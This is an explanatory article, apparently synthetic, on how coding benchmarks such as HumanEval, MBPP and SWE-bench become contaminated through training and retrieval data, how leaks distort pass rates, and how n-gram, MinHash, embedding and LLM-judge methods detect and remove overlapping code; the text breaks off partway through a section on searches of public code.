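# Contamination of code-generation benchmarks through retrieval libraries and finetuning data, and how it is removed

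## What contamination of a coding benchmark is and how it happens

A code-generation benchmark is a fixed set of programming problems that researchers use to measure how well a language model writes programs. Each problem has a prompt, which tells the model what program to write, and a set of tests, which automatically run that program on chosen inputs and compare its output with the right answer. Most problems also come with a reference solution, a correct program supplied by the benchmark's creators. The pass rate is the share of problems for which the model's code passes every test. AI companies promote new models with their pass rates, and other firms use them to choose tools, which is why Ganhotra (2026), in *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards*, wants every leaderboard to publish an audit trail.

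A pass rate measures programming skill only if the problems are new to the system. A benchmark is contaminated when its problems, their solutions, or close equivalents appear in the system's training data or in a code library it can search while answering. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) compares training on the answers to giving students the questions and solutions before a test. Some may not memorize anything, but they will still do better than students who saw nothing.

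### Four benchmarks

Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021) introduced OpenAI's HumanEval benchmark in *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*. They wrote its 164 Python problems by hand because their model had trained on much of GitHub, which already held solutions to problems from many sources. For example, more than ten public repositories had answers to problems from the contest site Codeforces. Each HumanEval prompt gives a function's name and inputs plus a short description, and an average of 7.7 tests per problem check the model's code. Chen and colleagues preferred tests to comparing the code with a reference solution because many different programs can solve the same problem.

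They also fixed the usual way of scoring. The model writes n programs for a problem, of which c pass. The chance that at least one of k programs drawn from the n is correct is then

pass@k = 1 − C(n−c, k) / C(n, k),

averaged over all problems, where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. With k = 1 this is simply c/n. A model that gets 20 of 200 attempts right has a pass@1 of 10% on that problem and a pass@10 of about 66%, so scores at different k are not comparable.

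MBPP (Mostly Basic Programming Problems) is Google's counterpart from the same summer. Crowdworkers with basic Python knowledge wrote its 974 short problems, each with a solution and three tests, and were allowed to consult the internet (Austin, Odena et al., 2021, *Program Synthesis with Large Language Models*). The test set contains 500 of these problems.

The 2024 version of *LiveCodeBench* (Jain, Han and colleagues, 2024) contains 511 programming contest problems from LeetCode, AtCoder and Codeforces, with about 17 tests per problem. It records the date of every contest, so an evaluator can choose to test a model only on problems that appeared after its training data ends.

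SWE-bench (Jimenez, Yang and colleagues, 2023) is closer to a programmer's daily work, with 2,294 tasks from 12 popular Python projects on GitHub. The model gets an issue (a bug report or feature request) and the project's code at the base commit, the recorded state just before the developers fixed the issue. It must write a patch (a set of line edits). At least one test has to go from failing to passing, and a median of 51 more check that nothing else broke. The reference solution is the patch that the developers merged. In August 2024 OpenAI released SWE-bench Verified, a subset of 500 tasks that engineers had reviewed. In February 2026 it stopped reporting scores on this subset, citing faulty tests as well as contamination. It recommended SWE-Bench Pro instead, but by July OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* (2026) had estimated that about 30% of that benchmark's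 tasks were broken.

### In the weights or in the prompt

Training adjusts a model's weights, the numbers that determine its output, so that the model predicts its training text better. Models are trained first on a very large general corpus (pretraining) and then on smaller sets of chosen examples (finetuning). If a HumanEval solution is somewhere in that text, the weights may retain a trace of it, and the model can then produce the solution when given only the problem. The strength of the trace depends partly on how often the solution occurred. The trace cannot simply be removed, so finding out what the model would have scored without it requires training a second model on cleaned data.

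Retrieval can contaminate a benchmark without changing the model's weights. In retrieval-augmented code generation, the system searches a library using the problem as its query and places the results in the prompt. *CODERAG-BENCH* (Wang, Asai and colleagues, 2024), for example, puts the five best-matching documents before the problem. If one of them contains the solution, the model only has to copy or adapt it. This contamination is easy to remove by deleting the document and running the test again.

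The retrieval library that Wang and colleagues built shows how benchmark answers can get into such a collection both on purpose and by accident. They deliberately included about 1,100 documents, each joining a HumanEval or MBPP problem to its reference solution, to measure how much perfect retrieval would help. The library also has 79,400 tutorial pages, 34,000 pages of library documentation, 23.5 million posts from the question-and-answer site Stack Overflow and 1.7 million GitHub files, any of which may contain an accidental copy. The posts and GitHub files come from RedPajama, a corpus that others use for pretraining. The same copy can therefore reach a system through both retrieval and pretraining, and deleting it from the library doesn't remove what the model learned from it. A coding agent that can browse the web or a project's later history can find answers in much the same way, but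 from a far larger collection.

### Exact, near and semantic duplicates

One MBPP problem is to check whether all the numbers in a list are different. The reference solution compares the length of the list with the length of the set of its values, since a set drops repeats. A condensed form of this solution is below, followed by two other programs that do the same thing.

```python
# Reference solution
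def test_distinct(data):
    return len(data) == len(set(data))

# Near-duplicate: other names, same program
def is_simple(graph):
    return 1.0 if len(graph) == len(set(graph)) else 0.0

# Semantic duplicate: "Check that no two guests share a birthday"
def no_shared_birthday(days):
    days = sorted(days)
    return all(a != b for a, b in zip(days, days[1:]))
```

An exact duplicate would be the reference solution with at most different spacing or comments. *Quantifying Contamination in Evaluating Code Generation Capabilities of Language Models* (Riddell, Ni and Cohan, 2024) reports the near-duplicate, from The Stack, a public collection of source code for training models. The programmer who wrote it was presumably checking a graph and may never have heard of MBPP, so an overlap need not come from copying. The birthday version is invented. It shares almost no words or lines with the original,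 but a model that has learned it has learned what the problem requires.

Software engineers had names for some of these kinds of duplication before language models. *The Fault in our Stars* (Siddiq, Dristi and colleagues, 2024) uses the standard scale of code clones. Type 1 clones differ only in layout and comments, type 2 clones may also differ in names, constants and data types, and type 3 clones have statements added, removed or changed. Exact duplicates correspond to type 1 and near-duplicates to types 2 and 3. The birthday program does not fit any of these types.

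Researchers disagree about how broadly to define semantic duplicates, and the definition substantially changes how much contamination they count. *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization* (Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues, 2026) counts a training item as a semantic duplicate if learning to solve it is enough to solve the test item, which includes more general problems as well as equivalent ones. *TRACER* (Di, Huang and Zhang, 2026) uses grades instead. It classes finding the largest number in a list as "functionally identical" to finding the maximum of an array and "nearly identical" to finding the maximum together with its position. Its loosest grade, "shared logic", covers tasks with different goals but the same method, such as finding the longest string with and without a rule for ties. In its hand-labelled sample of 540 pairs, 137 belonged to the two stricter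 grades and 128 to shared logic, so counting shared logic as contamination nearly doubles the total.

Very simple tasks are hard to classify under any definition of contamination. Austin and colleagues acknowledged that an exercise like reversing a string will surely occur somewhere in the training data. Di and colleagues discard pairs with such trivial tasks, reasoning that everybody teaches them and their presence leaks nothing specific. That seems fair, since the model has learned to do these tasks. But it also means that a benchmark full of beginners' exercises can appear less contaminated than one with harder problems, even if it overlaps more with the training data.

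### Where the copies come from

*On Leakage of Code Generation Evaluation Datasets* (Matton, Sherborne and colleagues at the AI company Cohere, 2024) names three sources of contamination: direct leakage, synthetic data, and overfitting to the test set when choosing between models.

Direct leakage starts when people copy benchmarks, which are small and popular files, into their own projects. When Matton and colleagues searched GitHub for the HumanEval prompts, they found each one at least 43 times, with a median of 99. Many hits were exact duplicates, like those left by forks (copied repositories). Anyone who collects GitHub code for a corpus or a library will collect some of these copies too. HumanEval's problems were new in 2021 because they were written by hand, but they did not stay new after publication.

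Tutorials and Stack Overflow posts are a less obvious channel for contamination, because they may have contained the solution before the benchmark existed. If an MBPP writer looked up a solution online, the answer was on the web before the problem was in the benchmark. Di and colleagues point out that benchmarks and finetuning sets draw on the same tutorials, contests and repositories. The problem is inherent in SWE-bench, because the project, the issue, the merged fix and the release notes that describe the change are all public.

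Users can also introduce contamination when they test commercial models by sending benchmark prompts through the company's interface. If the company later samples real usage, has annotators label it and trains on the result, the benchmark prompts enter training as ordinary customer data. Matton and colleagues point out that such prompts are often reworded or reformatted, which makes them harder for duplicate filters to catch. *Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?* (2026) also lists developers who deliberately train on test items to climb a leaderboard. Matton and colleagues say that intent makes no difference to how a score should be interpreted.

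Synthetic data is training material written by another model. A developer typically gathers coding prompts, has a strong model answer them, has a model write tests, and keeps the answers that pass. If the strong model was itself trained on HumanEval, its output can include reworded HumanEval problems. *Rethinking Benchmark and Contamination for Language Models with Rephrased Samples* (Yang, Chiang and colleagues, 2023) found reworded versions of 12.8% of HumanEval in CodeAlpaca, a finetuning set generated by GPT-3.5. Such overlap could also arise without copying, because the number of short, self-contained interview questions is limited. Matton and colleagues note that a dataset with 100,000 or more of them may cover most of what can be asked. The similarity they measured between synthetic sets and HumanEval does not settle which explanation is right. This matters little for the validity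 of the score, since the test problems are no longer new to the model either way.

Model selection can overfit a model to a benchmark even if no test item enters the training data. A developer trains several versions of a model and keeps whichever does best on HumanEval. Suppose ten versions are equally good, each with a 60% chance of solving any given problem. On 164 problems, their scores would vary by chance with a standard deviation of 3.8 points, and the best of the ten would average about 66%. The gain is smaller for real versions of one model, which tend to succeed and fail on the same problems, but it grows when the selection is repeated over many rounds of development. Matton and colleagues liken the practice to p-hacking, which is trying analyses until one gives a significant result. Jain and colleagues found that some finetuned open models did well on HumanEval and poorly on LiveCodeBench,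 which could result from either model selection or leaked finetuning data.

### What leaked problems do to a score

Suppose 20 of a benchmark's 164 problems have leaked, and a model solves 60% of the 144 clean problems and 95% of the leaked ones. On average it would pass 86.4 clean problems and 19 leaked ones, for a reported score of 105.4/164 = 64.3%.

The natural repair is to drop the 20 leaked problems and score the model on the other 144, which gives 60%. Whether this is the score the model would have had without the leak depends on a quantity that nobody observes, namely how many of the 20 it would have solved unaided. If f is the leaked share of the benchmark, c the pass rate on clean problems and u the unaided pass rate on the leaked ones, then

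true score = (1 − f) × c + f × u.

Rescoring a model on only the problems that did not leak gives its true score on the full benchmark only if the leaked problems would have been, on average, exactly as hard for that model as the rest.

| Unaided pass rate on the 20 leaked problems | True score | Error of the reported 64.3% | Error of the rescored 60% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% (easier than the rest) | 62.4% | +1.8 points | −2.4 points |
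| 60% (average) | 60.0% | +4.3 points | none |
| 40% (harder than the rest) | 57.6% | +6.7 points | +2.4 points |

If the leaked problems were easy enough, the corrected score is further from the truth than the contaminated one.

Spiesberger and colleagues found that easier Codeforces problems are more likely to have a semantic duplicate in the training data, probably because more people write about easy exercises. Riddell and colleagues removed the HumanEval problems that had a perfect match in The Stack, which made up 18.9% of the benchmark. The pass rate of StarCoderBase-15.5B, a model trained on The Stack, fell from 30.5% (50 of 164 problems) to 22.6% (30 of 133), so the model had solved 20 of the 31 removed problems.

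Models trained on a different corpus, The Pile, can be used to check whether the seen problems were just easy ones. On MBPP, the StarCoderBase models did better on the problems with a match in The Stack than on the others, while the models trained on The Pile generally did worse on those same problems. So easiness does not explain StarCoderBase's advantage there. The check is less informative for HumanEval, because the two corpora contain many of the same problems and the comparison models had seen them too.

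Rescoring also assumes that a leaked problem raises the score only on itself, and that the search has found every leaked problem. Spiesberger and colleagues report gains on other problems of the same benchmark too; if so, the remaining 144 are not clean either. If the search finds only 10 of the 20 leaked problems, the rescored benchmark has 154 problems, the model passes 95.9 of them, and the supposedly clean score is 62.3%.

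## How overlapping code is found and removed

The leaked problems that a search finds depend on how it compares code. The cheapest methods look up fingerprints of whole files, while the most expensive has a language model compare two problem descriptions, at about a cent per pair. The cheap methods mostly find copies, and finding paraphrases requires the expensive ones.

Developers use several of the same algorithms for deduplication and decontamination. Deduplication compares the items of a corpus with one another and keeps one copy of each. Decontamination compares the corpus with a benchmark and removes every copy of the benchmark's problems. A perfectly deduplicated corpus can therefore still contain all of HumanEval once. Settings that suit deduplication may be too lax for decontamination, because a missed benchmark problem can inflate a score, while a missed repeat wastes some computing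 time. In its report on the Mify-Coder model, *STATE-OF-THE-ART SMALL LANGUAGE CODER MODEL* (2025), Infosys describes using a separate method for each. It deduplicated its mathematics data with a fuzzy comparison of documents and removed benchmark items by searching for shared runs of tokens.

MBPP problem 297 is a good test case for all the methods. The task is to flatten a nested list, such as turning [1, [2, [3]]] into [1, 2, 3]. Spiesberger and colleagues found a semantic duplicate of it in Dolmino, part of the pretraining data of the open model Olmo 3. Both programs are below, with names shortened and comments removed.

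```python
# Reference solution to MBPP 297
def flatten_list(items):
    out = []
    if not items: return out
    stack = [list(items)]
    while stack:
        top = stack.pop()
        last = top.pop()
        if top: stack.append(top)
        if isinstance(last, list):
            if last: stack.append(list(last))
        else: out.append(last)
    out.reverse()
    return out

# Semantic duplicate from Dolmino
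def flatten_nested_list(nested):
    flat = []
    for item in nested:
        if isinstance(item, list):
            flat.extend(flatten_nested_list(item))
        else:
            flat.append(item)
    return flat
```

The reference solution keeps a stack of unfinished lists, takes items from the end and reverses the result. The Dolmino program starts from the front and calls itself whenever it reaches another list.

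### Exact and substring matching

An exact search first normalises each text, for instance by deleting comments and collapsing spaces. It then computes a hash, a short number that is the same for identical texts and almost certainly different for different ones. Looking up a benchmark item's hash in a table of the corpus's hashes takes very little time, however large the corpus is. The method finds only type 1 clones, because renaming one variable or adding one line above the function changes the hash. Exact matching is therefore much more useful on finetuning sets, where each example is usually a single problem, than on files from GitHub.

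Substring matching can find a benchmark item even when other code surrounds it. The program keeps only letters and digits, takes runs of 50 characters from the item, and searches for them anywhere in the corpus. This can miss short solutions. The condensed `test_distinct` solution in the previous section has 42 characters, so it contains no run of 50 unless the search includes the problem's description. Ordinary code can also cause false matches. Many data-analysis scripts open by importing numpy, pandas and matplotlib, and those three lines have 58 characters without spaces and dots. A benchmark solution that begins with them would match many unrelated files.

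Neither method detects the flattening pair. The longest run of letters and digits that the two texts share is 12 characters (`ifisinstance`, for example).

### Shared runs of tokens

An n-gram is a run of n consecutive tokens, where a token is a word, a name or a symbol. To find overlapping code, a program stores all the benchmark's n-grams in a table, then reads through the corpus once and reports every match. In the simplest version, a single shared 13-gram counts as contamination, though Spiesberger and colleagues found values of n from 10 to 20 in developers' reports.

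An n-gram search with a small n produces false matches. If every symbol counts as a token, the line `for i in range(len(arr)):` has 11, so a 10-gram search will match any two programs that contain it. A 13-gram search needs a longer shared passage, such as that line followed by an inner loop beginning `for j in`, which makes 14 tokens. How the search splits text into tokens matters as much as n. Splitting at spaces turns the same line into four tokens, so 13 tokens can cover three lines of code.

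Edits cause the more serious failure, because changing one token breaks the match for every n-gram that includes it. A 40-token solution has 28 13-grams. Changing one token in the middle breaks 13 of them, and changing the 13th, 26th and 39th tokens breaks all 28. The longest run that `test_distinct` shares with its near-duplicate from The Stack is six tokens, which is too short for a 13-gram match.

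A leakage ratio replaces the yes-or-no answer with a proportion. In *daVinci-Dev* (2026), a report on a coding model, the developers join each benchmark problem's prompt to its reference solution and collect the set Ge of distinct 13-grams in the result. They collect a set Gx from each training sample in the same way and compute

leakage ratio = |Ge ∩ Gx| / |Ge|,

the share of the problem's 13-grams that also occur in the sample. A problem's contamination score is its highest ratio with any one sample. The developers set the limit at 0.10 by hand, after examining cases with high overlap. They took the procedure from Wang, He and colleagues (2024), in *How Do Your Code LLMs Perform?*, who average the highest ratios over all the problems to get one figure for a whole finetuning set. Most of the sets they examined scored about 5% against HumanEval, which is probably the overlap to expect from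 ordinary Python.

The 40-token solution with one changed token in the middle has a ratio of 15/28, or 54%, which is well above a limit of 10%. Changing the 13th and 26th tokens lowers the ratio to 2/28, or 7%, so the solution passes.

Because Ge includes the prompt, even a verbatim copy of the solution can fall below the limit. A sample that copies only the solution shares at most those 28 13-grams with the whole item, which is too few if the prompt is longer than 252 tokens. The score is also the maximum over all samples, so adding samples can raise it but never lower it. A limit that suits 100,000 finetuning examples may therefore flag too much in daVinci-Dev's corpus of about ten million pull requests (proposed code changes).

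The flattening pair has a leakage ratio of zero, because its longest shared run is only four tokens.

### MinHash and the embedded answer

Deduplication is harder to scale than a benchmark search because it compares the files in a corpus with each other. Ten million files make about 50 trillion pairs. MinHash with locality-sensitive hashing finds the similar pairs without comparing them all.

The method treats each file as the set of its n-grams, or shingles, and measures the similarity of two files A and B by the Jaccard index,

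J(A, B) = |A ∩ B| / |A ∪ B|.

To estimate J quickly, the program applies a hash function to every shingle in a file and keeps only the smallest value. Each shingle in the union of the two files is equally likely to have the smallest hash, and the files have the same minimum exactly when that shingle is in both, so the probability of a match is J. Repeating this with 100 different hash functions gives each file a signature of 100 numbers, and the fraction of positions where two signatures match is an estimate of J.

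Locality-sensitive hashing then cuts each signature into b bands of r numbers. Two files become candidates for a closer comparison if all r numbers agree in at least one band. For files with similarity s, a given band agrees with probability s^r, so the chance that the pair becomes a candidate is

1 − (1 − s^r)^b.

Files that agree in a band land in the same slot of a hash table, and the program never has to look at the other pairs. The choice of b and r fixes how similar two files must be before they are likely to meet:

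| Similarity s | 20 bands of 5 | 10 bands of 11 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.05 | 0.00002 |
| 0.5 | 0.47 | 0.005 |
| 0.75 | 0.996 | 0.35 |
| 0.8 | 0.9996 | 0.59 |
| 0.9 | above 0.9999 | 0.98 |

The right-hand column shows the settings Infosys chose for its mathematics data, which are 110 hash functions, 5-token shingles and a nominal limit of 0.75. Only about a third of pairs with a similarity of exactly 0.75 become candidates. This is defensible for deduplication because it avoids many comparisons of pairs below the limit, but a decontamination step with the same settings would miss 41% of pairs at similarity 0.8. Some researchers do use MinHash to look for benchmarks in training data. *LessLeak-Bench* (2025), for example, uses it to compare 83 software engineering benchmarks with StarCoder's pretraining data.

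A worse failure is that comparing whole files can miss a verbatim copy of a short solution, and no sensible choice of b and r fixes this. Suppose a 4,000-token file contains a verbatim copy of a 40-token benchmark solution. The file has 3,988 13-grams, including all 28 of the solution's, so the leakage ratio is 100%. The Jaccard similarity is only 28/3,988, or about 0.7%, because its denominator includes every 13-gram in the file. With 20 bands of 5 rows, the chance that the file and the solution become a candidate pair is about 3 in 10 billion.

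A developer who wants to keep MinHash can first cut the files into functions or short windows. A 60-token window that contains the whole solution has a similarity of 28/48, or 58%, with that solution and becomes a candidate match about 75% of the time.

None of this helps with the flattening pair, because the two programs have no 5-token run in common. Their similarity on 5-token shingles is therefore zero, and MinHash cannot pair them.

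### Syntax trees and code clones

A parser turns a program into a syntax tree, with the function at the root, its statements as branches, and names and constants as leaves. The tree leaves out layout and comments, so type 1 clones have identical trees. Type 2 clones have identical trees once a placeholder replaces every name and constant. To find type 3 clones, a tool has to accept partial matches. Clone researchers also recognise a fourth type, programs that do the same thing with different code. The birthday program in the previous section is an example, and comparing trees does not reliably find it.

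Placeholders also help n-gram searches find some near-duplicates. When the same placeholder replaces every name, the near-duplicate of `test_distinct` shares a run of 12 tokens with the original, so a 10-gram search finds it but a 13-gram search does not.

On the flattening pair they have an odd effect. With N in place of every name, both programs contain this run of 18 tokens:

`: N . N ( N ( N ) ) else : N . N ( N )`

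A 13-gram search would now correctly flag the pair, but on weak evidence. In the matching run, one branch of a condition passes the result of a method call and the other passes a plain value, and plenty of Python code unrelated to nested lists does the same. A tool that compares whole trees would most likely miss the pair, because the trees are quite different: one program uses a `while` loop with a stack and the other uses a `for` loop with recursion.

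Tree comparison also needs code that parses, preferably in one language. The Dolmino text, as Spiesberger and colleagues print it, begins partway through a documentation comment, and a Python parser would reject it. Of the MBPP duplicates they sorted by type, 7.9% were in a different programming language from the reference solution. Di and colleagues make the more basic objection that benchmarks specify tasks mainly in natural language and one task can have many correct programs, so two items can pose the same task with almost no code in common.

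### Embedding similarity

An embedding model turns a text into a vector, a long list of numbers, so that texts with similar meanings point in similar directions. The usual measure is the cosine of the angle between two vectors u and v,

cos(u, v) = (u · v) / (|u| |v|),

which is 1 for vectors in the same direction and near 0 for unrelated ones. The developer embeds each text once and then finds every benchmark item's nearest neighbours with simple arithmetic. The expensive part is the embedding. Spiesberger and colleagues needed about two days on eight H100 processors for 260 GB of text, and their budget restricted them to a 1% sample of Olmo 3's pretraining data.

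Researchers differ in what they embed. *WaveCoder* (2023) compares reference solutions with training code, which works well for finding copied programs. Di and colleagues compare task descriptions, which can also match solutions written in different languages or with different algorithms. Spiesberger and colleagues embed passages of raw text. They compare MBPP's descriptions and solutions separately with the pretraining data, but join each description to its solution when comparing with the finetuning data, where each example is a prompt with its response.

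Embedding search matches texts that share a subject as well as texts that share a task. In *Llama-3.1-FoundationAI-SecurityLLM-8B-Instruct Technical Report*, Weerawardhena, Kassianik and colleagues (2025) describe a search, done for a Cisco cybersecurity model, that paired a question about preventing SQL injection, a common attack on databases, with a request for a short article on input validation. They also checked HumanEval against the finetuning data of the open model Tülu 3. Exact matching and 8-gram matching flagged none of the 164 problems, embedding similarity flagged all of them, and a language model that reviewed the matches upheld 46.3%.

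Combining methods this way can leave gaps. Weerawardhena and colleagues discard pairs with a cosine similarity above 0.95, reasoning that exact matching has already found them. But a copy with two or three changed words could score above 0.95 without matching exactly, and then only the 8-gram search could find it.

A similarity cut-off that works for one embedding model or subject may not work for another. Weerawardhena and colleagues raised theirs to 0.8 because security texts resemble one another anyway. Spiesberger and colleagues use rank instead and take candidates for each MBPP problem from the most similar 0.1% of each dataset, which is how they found the flattening pair. Ranking always yields candidates, even from a corpus with no duplicates, so somebody has to check them.

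### Language models as judges

An LLM judge is a language model that reads two items and labels the pair. For MBPP, Spiesberger and colleagues instruct Gemini 3 Flash to compare the tasks and ignore the code. It chooses among five labels:

- exact: nearly the same wording
- equivalent: the same task in other words
- subset: the benchmark task is a special case of the training task
- superset: the training task covers only part of the benchmark task
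- unrelated

Pairs labelled exact, equivalent or subset count as semantic duplicates. A stronger model, Gemini 3 Pro, then rereads the flagged pairs and checks whether the training item supplies the algorithm that the benchmark problem needs. The pipeline accepted the Dolmino program as a duplicate of problem 297. It also found a second flattening exercise, in Olmo 3's finetuning data, and labelled it equivalent.

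Judging is practical only after a method that needs less compute has reduced the number of pairs. The 257 MBPP problems in Spiesberger and colleagues' test set require up to 128,500 judgements, even with 100 candidates per problem from each of five datasets. To reduce the compute needed for filtering, they used the judge's labels to finetune two smaller open models as classifiers.

The verdicts depend heavily on the definition in the prompt. MBPP problem 431 is to decide whether two lists have any element in common, and the judge accepted a training example that lists the common elements. That seems right, since one only has to check whether the resulting list is empty. Problem 125 is to find the largest difference between the number of 0s and the number of 1s in any substring, and the judge accepted an exercise on finding the largest sum of consecutive numbers in a list. That solution carries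 over only if the model counts each 0 as 1 and each 1 as −1, and a stricter judge could argue that finding this step is most of the problem.

The judge also compares tasks without checking that the training code works. One accepted duplicate is meant to compute the volume of a sphere in a C-like language, where `4/3` is integer division and equals 1, so the function returns three quarters of the correct volume.

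### TRACER

Di and colleagues combine rewriting, embedding and judging in TRACER, a pipeline that compares a benchmark with a finetuning corpus. An LLM first rewrites every task description to fit one template, a short statement of the goal, input, output and constraints. For instance, HumanEval problem 61 is a Python function header with a comment and four worked examples, while a matching exercise in the finetuning set Magicoder is a paragraph of instructions. After rewriting, each is a single sentence about checking that parentheses pair up. The LLM occasionally omits an edge case that distinguishes two tasks.

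An embedding model then scores each pair of rewritten descriptions. Pairs at 0.9 or above count as functionally identical, and pairs at 0.6 or below count as unrelated. Di and colleagues tuned both limits on 225 hand-labelled pairs. The lower limit kept more than 90% of the contaminated pairs, and more than 90% of the pairs above the upper limit really were identical tasks. Mistakes at this stage are final, because the judge reads only the pairs in between. It puts each of those into one of four categories:

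| Category | Test in the judge's prompt | Example from the prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Functionally identical | The solution to one task solves the other with no changes | Check for a palindrome; do the same in Ruby |
| Nearly identical | Same problem and core logic, with small differences in constraints, data types or format | Return the numbers from 0 to n as a string; print them in C++ |
| Shared logic | Different problems, same algorithm | Return the k largest numbers; return the two largest |
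| Unrelated | No common algorithm | Check whether any two numbers are closer than a threshold; find the k numbers closest to x |

The palindrome example shows that "no changes" refers to the method, since a Python solution will not run as Ruby. The categories also do not distinguish which of the two tasks the model has learned. A model that has learned to return the k largest numbers can return the two largest, but a model that has learned only to return the two largest may not be able to return the k largest. Spiesberger and colleagues would count only the first case as a duplicate, whereas TRACER gives both the same label.

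Finally, an LLM screens out trivial tasks. The prompt defines a trivial task as a single operation that returns a simple value and corresponds to a built-in function such as `abs` or `max`. If either task in a pair fits this definition, the pair no longer counts as contaminated. This step removed 18.6% of the pairs that the earlier stages had labelled as contaminated. Taken literally, the definition also covers finding the largest number in a list, which Di and colleagues use as an example of functionally identical tasks.

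MBPP problem 297 would remain after the screening, since it returns a list and Python has no built-in function for the task. TRACER should detect the flattening exercise in the finetuning data if the embedding score is above 0.6. The exercise has a full description and differs from problem 297 mainly in that its lists hold only integers. TRACER is less suited to the Dolmino program, which has a documentation comment where TRACER expects a task description.

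The embedding stage cut the cost of judging with GPT-5 from $1,635.90 to $128.60, by reducing the number of pairs to read from 171,654 to 13,489 and the token count from 163.59 million to 12.86 million. The 171,654 pairs already excluded most possible pairs, because Di and colleagues had kept only those with a similarity above 0.5. Comparing all 164 HumanEval problems with the roughly 20,000 examples in CodeAlpaca would make about 3.3 million pairs, which would cost around $31,000 to judge at the same price per pair. Rewriting the descriptions is cheap by comparison, since each one is rewritten only once.

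### Dropping the example, the file or the problem

After a search flags a match, a developer can delete the training example, delete the file or project it came from, or keep the data and drop the problem from the benchmark.

Cleaning usually removes only a small share of the data. The finetuning set Magicoder-Evol-Instruct had an average leakage ratio of 43.2% against HumanEval. Wang, He and colleagues reduced it to 4.9% by removing 3,120 of the 111,183 examples, or 2.8%. That is about 19 examples for every HumanEval problem, so deleting only the closest match to each problem would have left most of them in. They suspect that some leaked examples remain. The low ratio after cleaning cannot rule this out, because they used the same n-grams to choose the deletions and to measure the result. *WaveCoder* has the same weakness, as it uses embeddings both to clean a finetuning set and to show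 that the similarity fell.

Deduplication can help remove edited copies of benchmark solutions if the developer records the groups of near-copies it finds. Suppose a corpus contains a verbatim copy of a solution and an edited one. An n-gram search may find only the verbatim copy, and it may find neither if deduplication has already discarded that copy and kept the edited one. The developer can remove both by searching every copy in the group, including discarded ones, and deleting the whole group if any copy matches.

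For long files, the developer has to decide how much to delete. Removing the 4,000-token file in the earlier example discards 3,960 tokens of other code, while removing only the 40 matching tokens may leave comments or tests that give the answer away. For SWE-bench, deleting by project is simpler. daVinci-Dev removed every pull request from the projects in SWE-bench Verified. This requires no text matching or threshold, but it discards all the legitimate work on those projects and would miss a renamed copy of one. The filter also covers only the data added to Qwen2.5, the pretrained model that daVinci-Dev started from, so it could not change what Qwen2.5 had learned in pretraining.

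Dropping problems from the benchmark is the only one of these remedies that works after training without a second training run. The daVinci-Dev developers removed the 24 HumanEval problems that reached the 0.10 limit, about 15% of the benchmark. The dropped problems may have been easier or harder than the rest, and removing them also makes scores difficult to compare. Another developer's corpus will overlap with a different set of problems, so a pass rate on the remaining 140 means little next to another model's pass rate on all 164, unless both models are scored again on the same problems.

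## What searches of training and finetuning data have found

### What developers report removing

Reports on new models often include a short passage on decontamination. Spiesberger and colleagues collected these passages for nine models released between 2020 and 2025.

| Model | Shared n-grams | Other checks |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 (OpenAI) | n = 13 | – |
| GPT-4 (OpenAI) | – | shared substrings |
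| Qwen (Alibaba) | n = 13 | – |
| Llama 3 (Meta) | – | exact matches |
| Qwen2.5-Math (Alibaba) | n = 13 | – |
| DeepSeek-R1 (DeepSeek) | n = 10 | – |
| Gemini 2.5 (Google) | n not given | a "semantic" check |
| Claude Opus 4.5 (Anthropic) | n = 20 | exact matches, shared substrings |
| Olmo 3 (Ai2) | n = 13 | further steps on n-gram hits |

Nearly all of these checks look for shared wording. Google mentions a semantic check for Gemini 2.5 but doesn't explain how it works. Ai2, the institute that develops Olmo, applies further steps after its n-gram search, but only to items the search flagged. Those steps can keep wrongly flagged items from being removed, but they cannot find paraphrases the search missed. Developers of newer models often leave decontamination out of their reports or refer readers to an older report.

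In *CIDR*, Savenkov (2026) finetuned a small coding model on part of the collection of Fermatix AI, Savenkov's employer, which licenses other firms' private source code as training data. Before training, Savenkov deleted every file that shared a run of 13 tokens with a HumanEval or MBPP solution, either in the original Python or translated into PHP, JavaScript, TypeScript or Rust. The filter deleted 907 of 404,720 files (0.22%), of which 850 matched a translated solution and 57 matched a Python original. A single MBPP task accounted for 380 deletions because its PHP translation contains a common idiom for partitioning a list.

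Savenkov concludes that most of the 907 files were not copies of benchmark solutions, but deleted them to be safe. The code's origin supports this conclusion, because the firms had never published it and Fermatix's reviewers had rejected coursework, tutorials and interview assignments, where short exercises usually occur. So 0.22% is probably close to the rate at which a 13-gram search with this index flags ordinary code by accident. At that rate, a search of ten million files would produce about 22,000 accidental matches, so a large removal count is weak evidence of heavy contamination.

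Deduplication removes much more data than searches for benchmark contamination do, but it serves a different purpose. *Seed-Coder* (2025) reports that preprocessing cut the raw GitHub data for ByteDance's coding models by about 98%. That step dropped repeated files and files with syntax errors, so one copy of a benchmark solution could still remain. ByteDance also trained on 74 million commits (recorded changes to a project) from about 140,000 repositories with at least 100 stars, 10 forks, 100 commits and 100 days of activity. For each commit, the model read the commit message and parts of the earlier code and predicted the change. This task is close to the one in SWE-bench, and the popular projects behind SWE-bench would easily meet the selection criteria. A developer who uses such data therefore has to exclude those projects by name, as the developers of daVinci-Dev did.

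The main weakness of all these reports is that a developer can count only what its filter found. Riddell and colleagues found matching solutions to about a fifth of HumanEval and about a fifth of MBPP in The Stack, even though its developers had already removed string matches for both benchmarks. Ai2 published its decontamination procedure and a score for Olmo 3 on ZebraLogic, a benchmark of 1,000 logic puzzles. Spiesberger and colleagues then found verbatim copies of at least 49.5% of the puzzles in the model's reinforcement learning data. Ai2 has since fixed the error. Outsiders could find the copies only because Ai2 publishes its training data, so the discovery is no reason to think Olmo is more contaminated than closed models.

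### Copies of solutions in public code

Riddell and colleagues searched the GitHub part of The Pile (95 GiB) and the Python part of The Stack (60 GB) for the reference solutions of HumanEval and of MBPP's 500 test problems. For each solution, they moved a window of the same length through every file, one character at a time. They scored each position by edit distance, the fewest single-character insertions, deletions and substitutions needed to turn one text into the other. They adjusted the scores for length, so that 100 means the texts are identical.

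They then compared the 500 highest-scoring passages for each problem with the solution again, using Dolos, a tool that teachers use to detect plagiarism in programming assignments. Dolos compares syntax trees and so ignores names and layout. A passage's final score was the higher of its first score and its Dolos score. They used Dolos only on this shortlist because they estimated that searching just The Stack's Python files with it for MBPP would take 520,000 CPU hours, or about 59 years on one processor.

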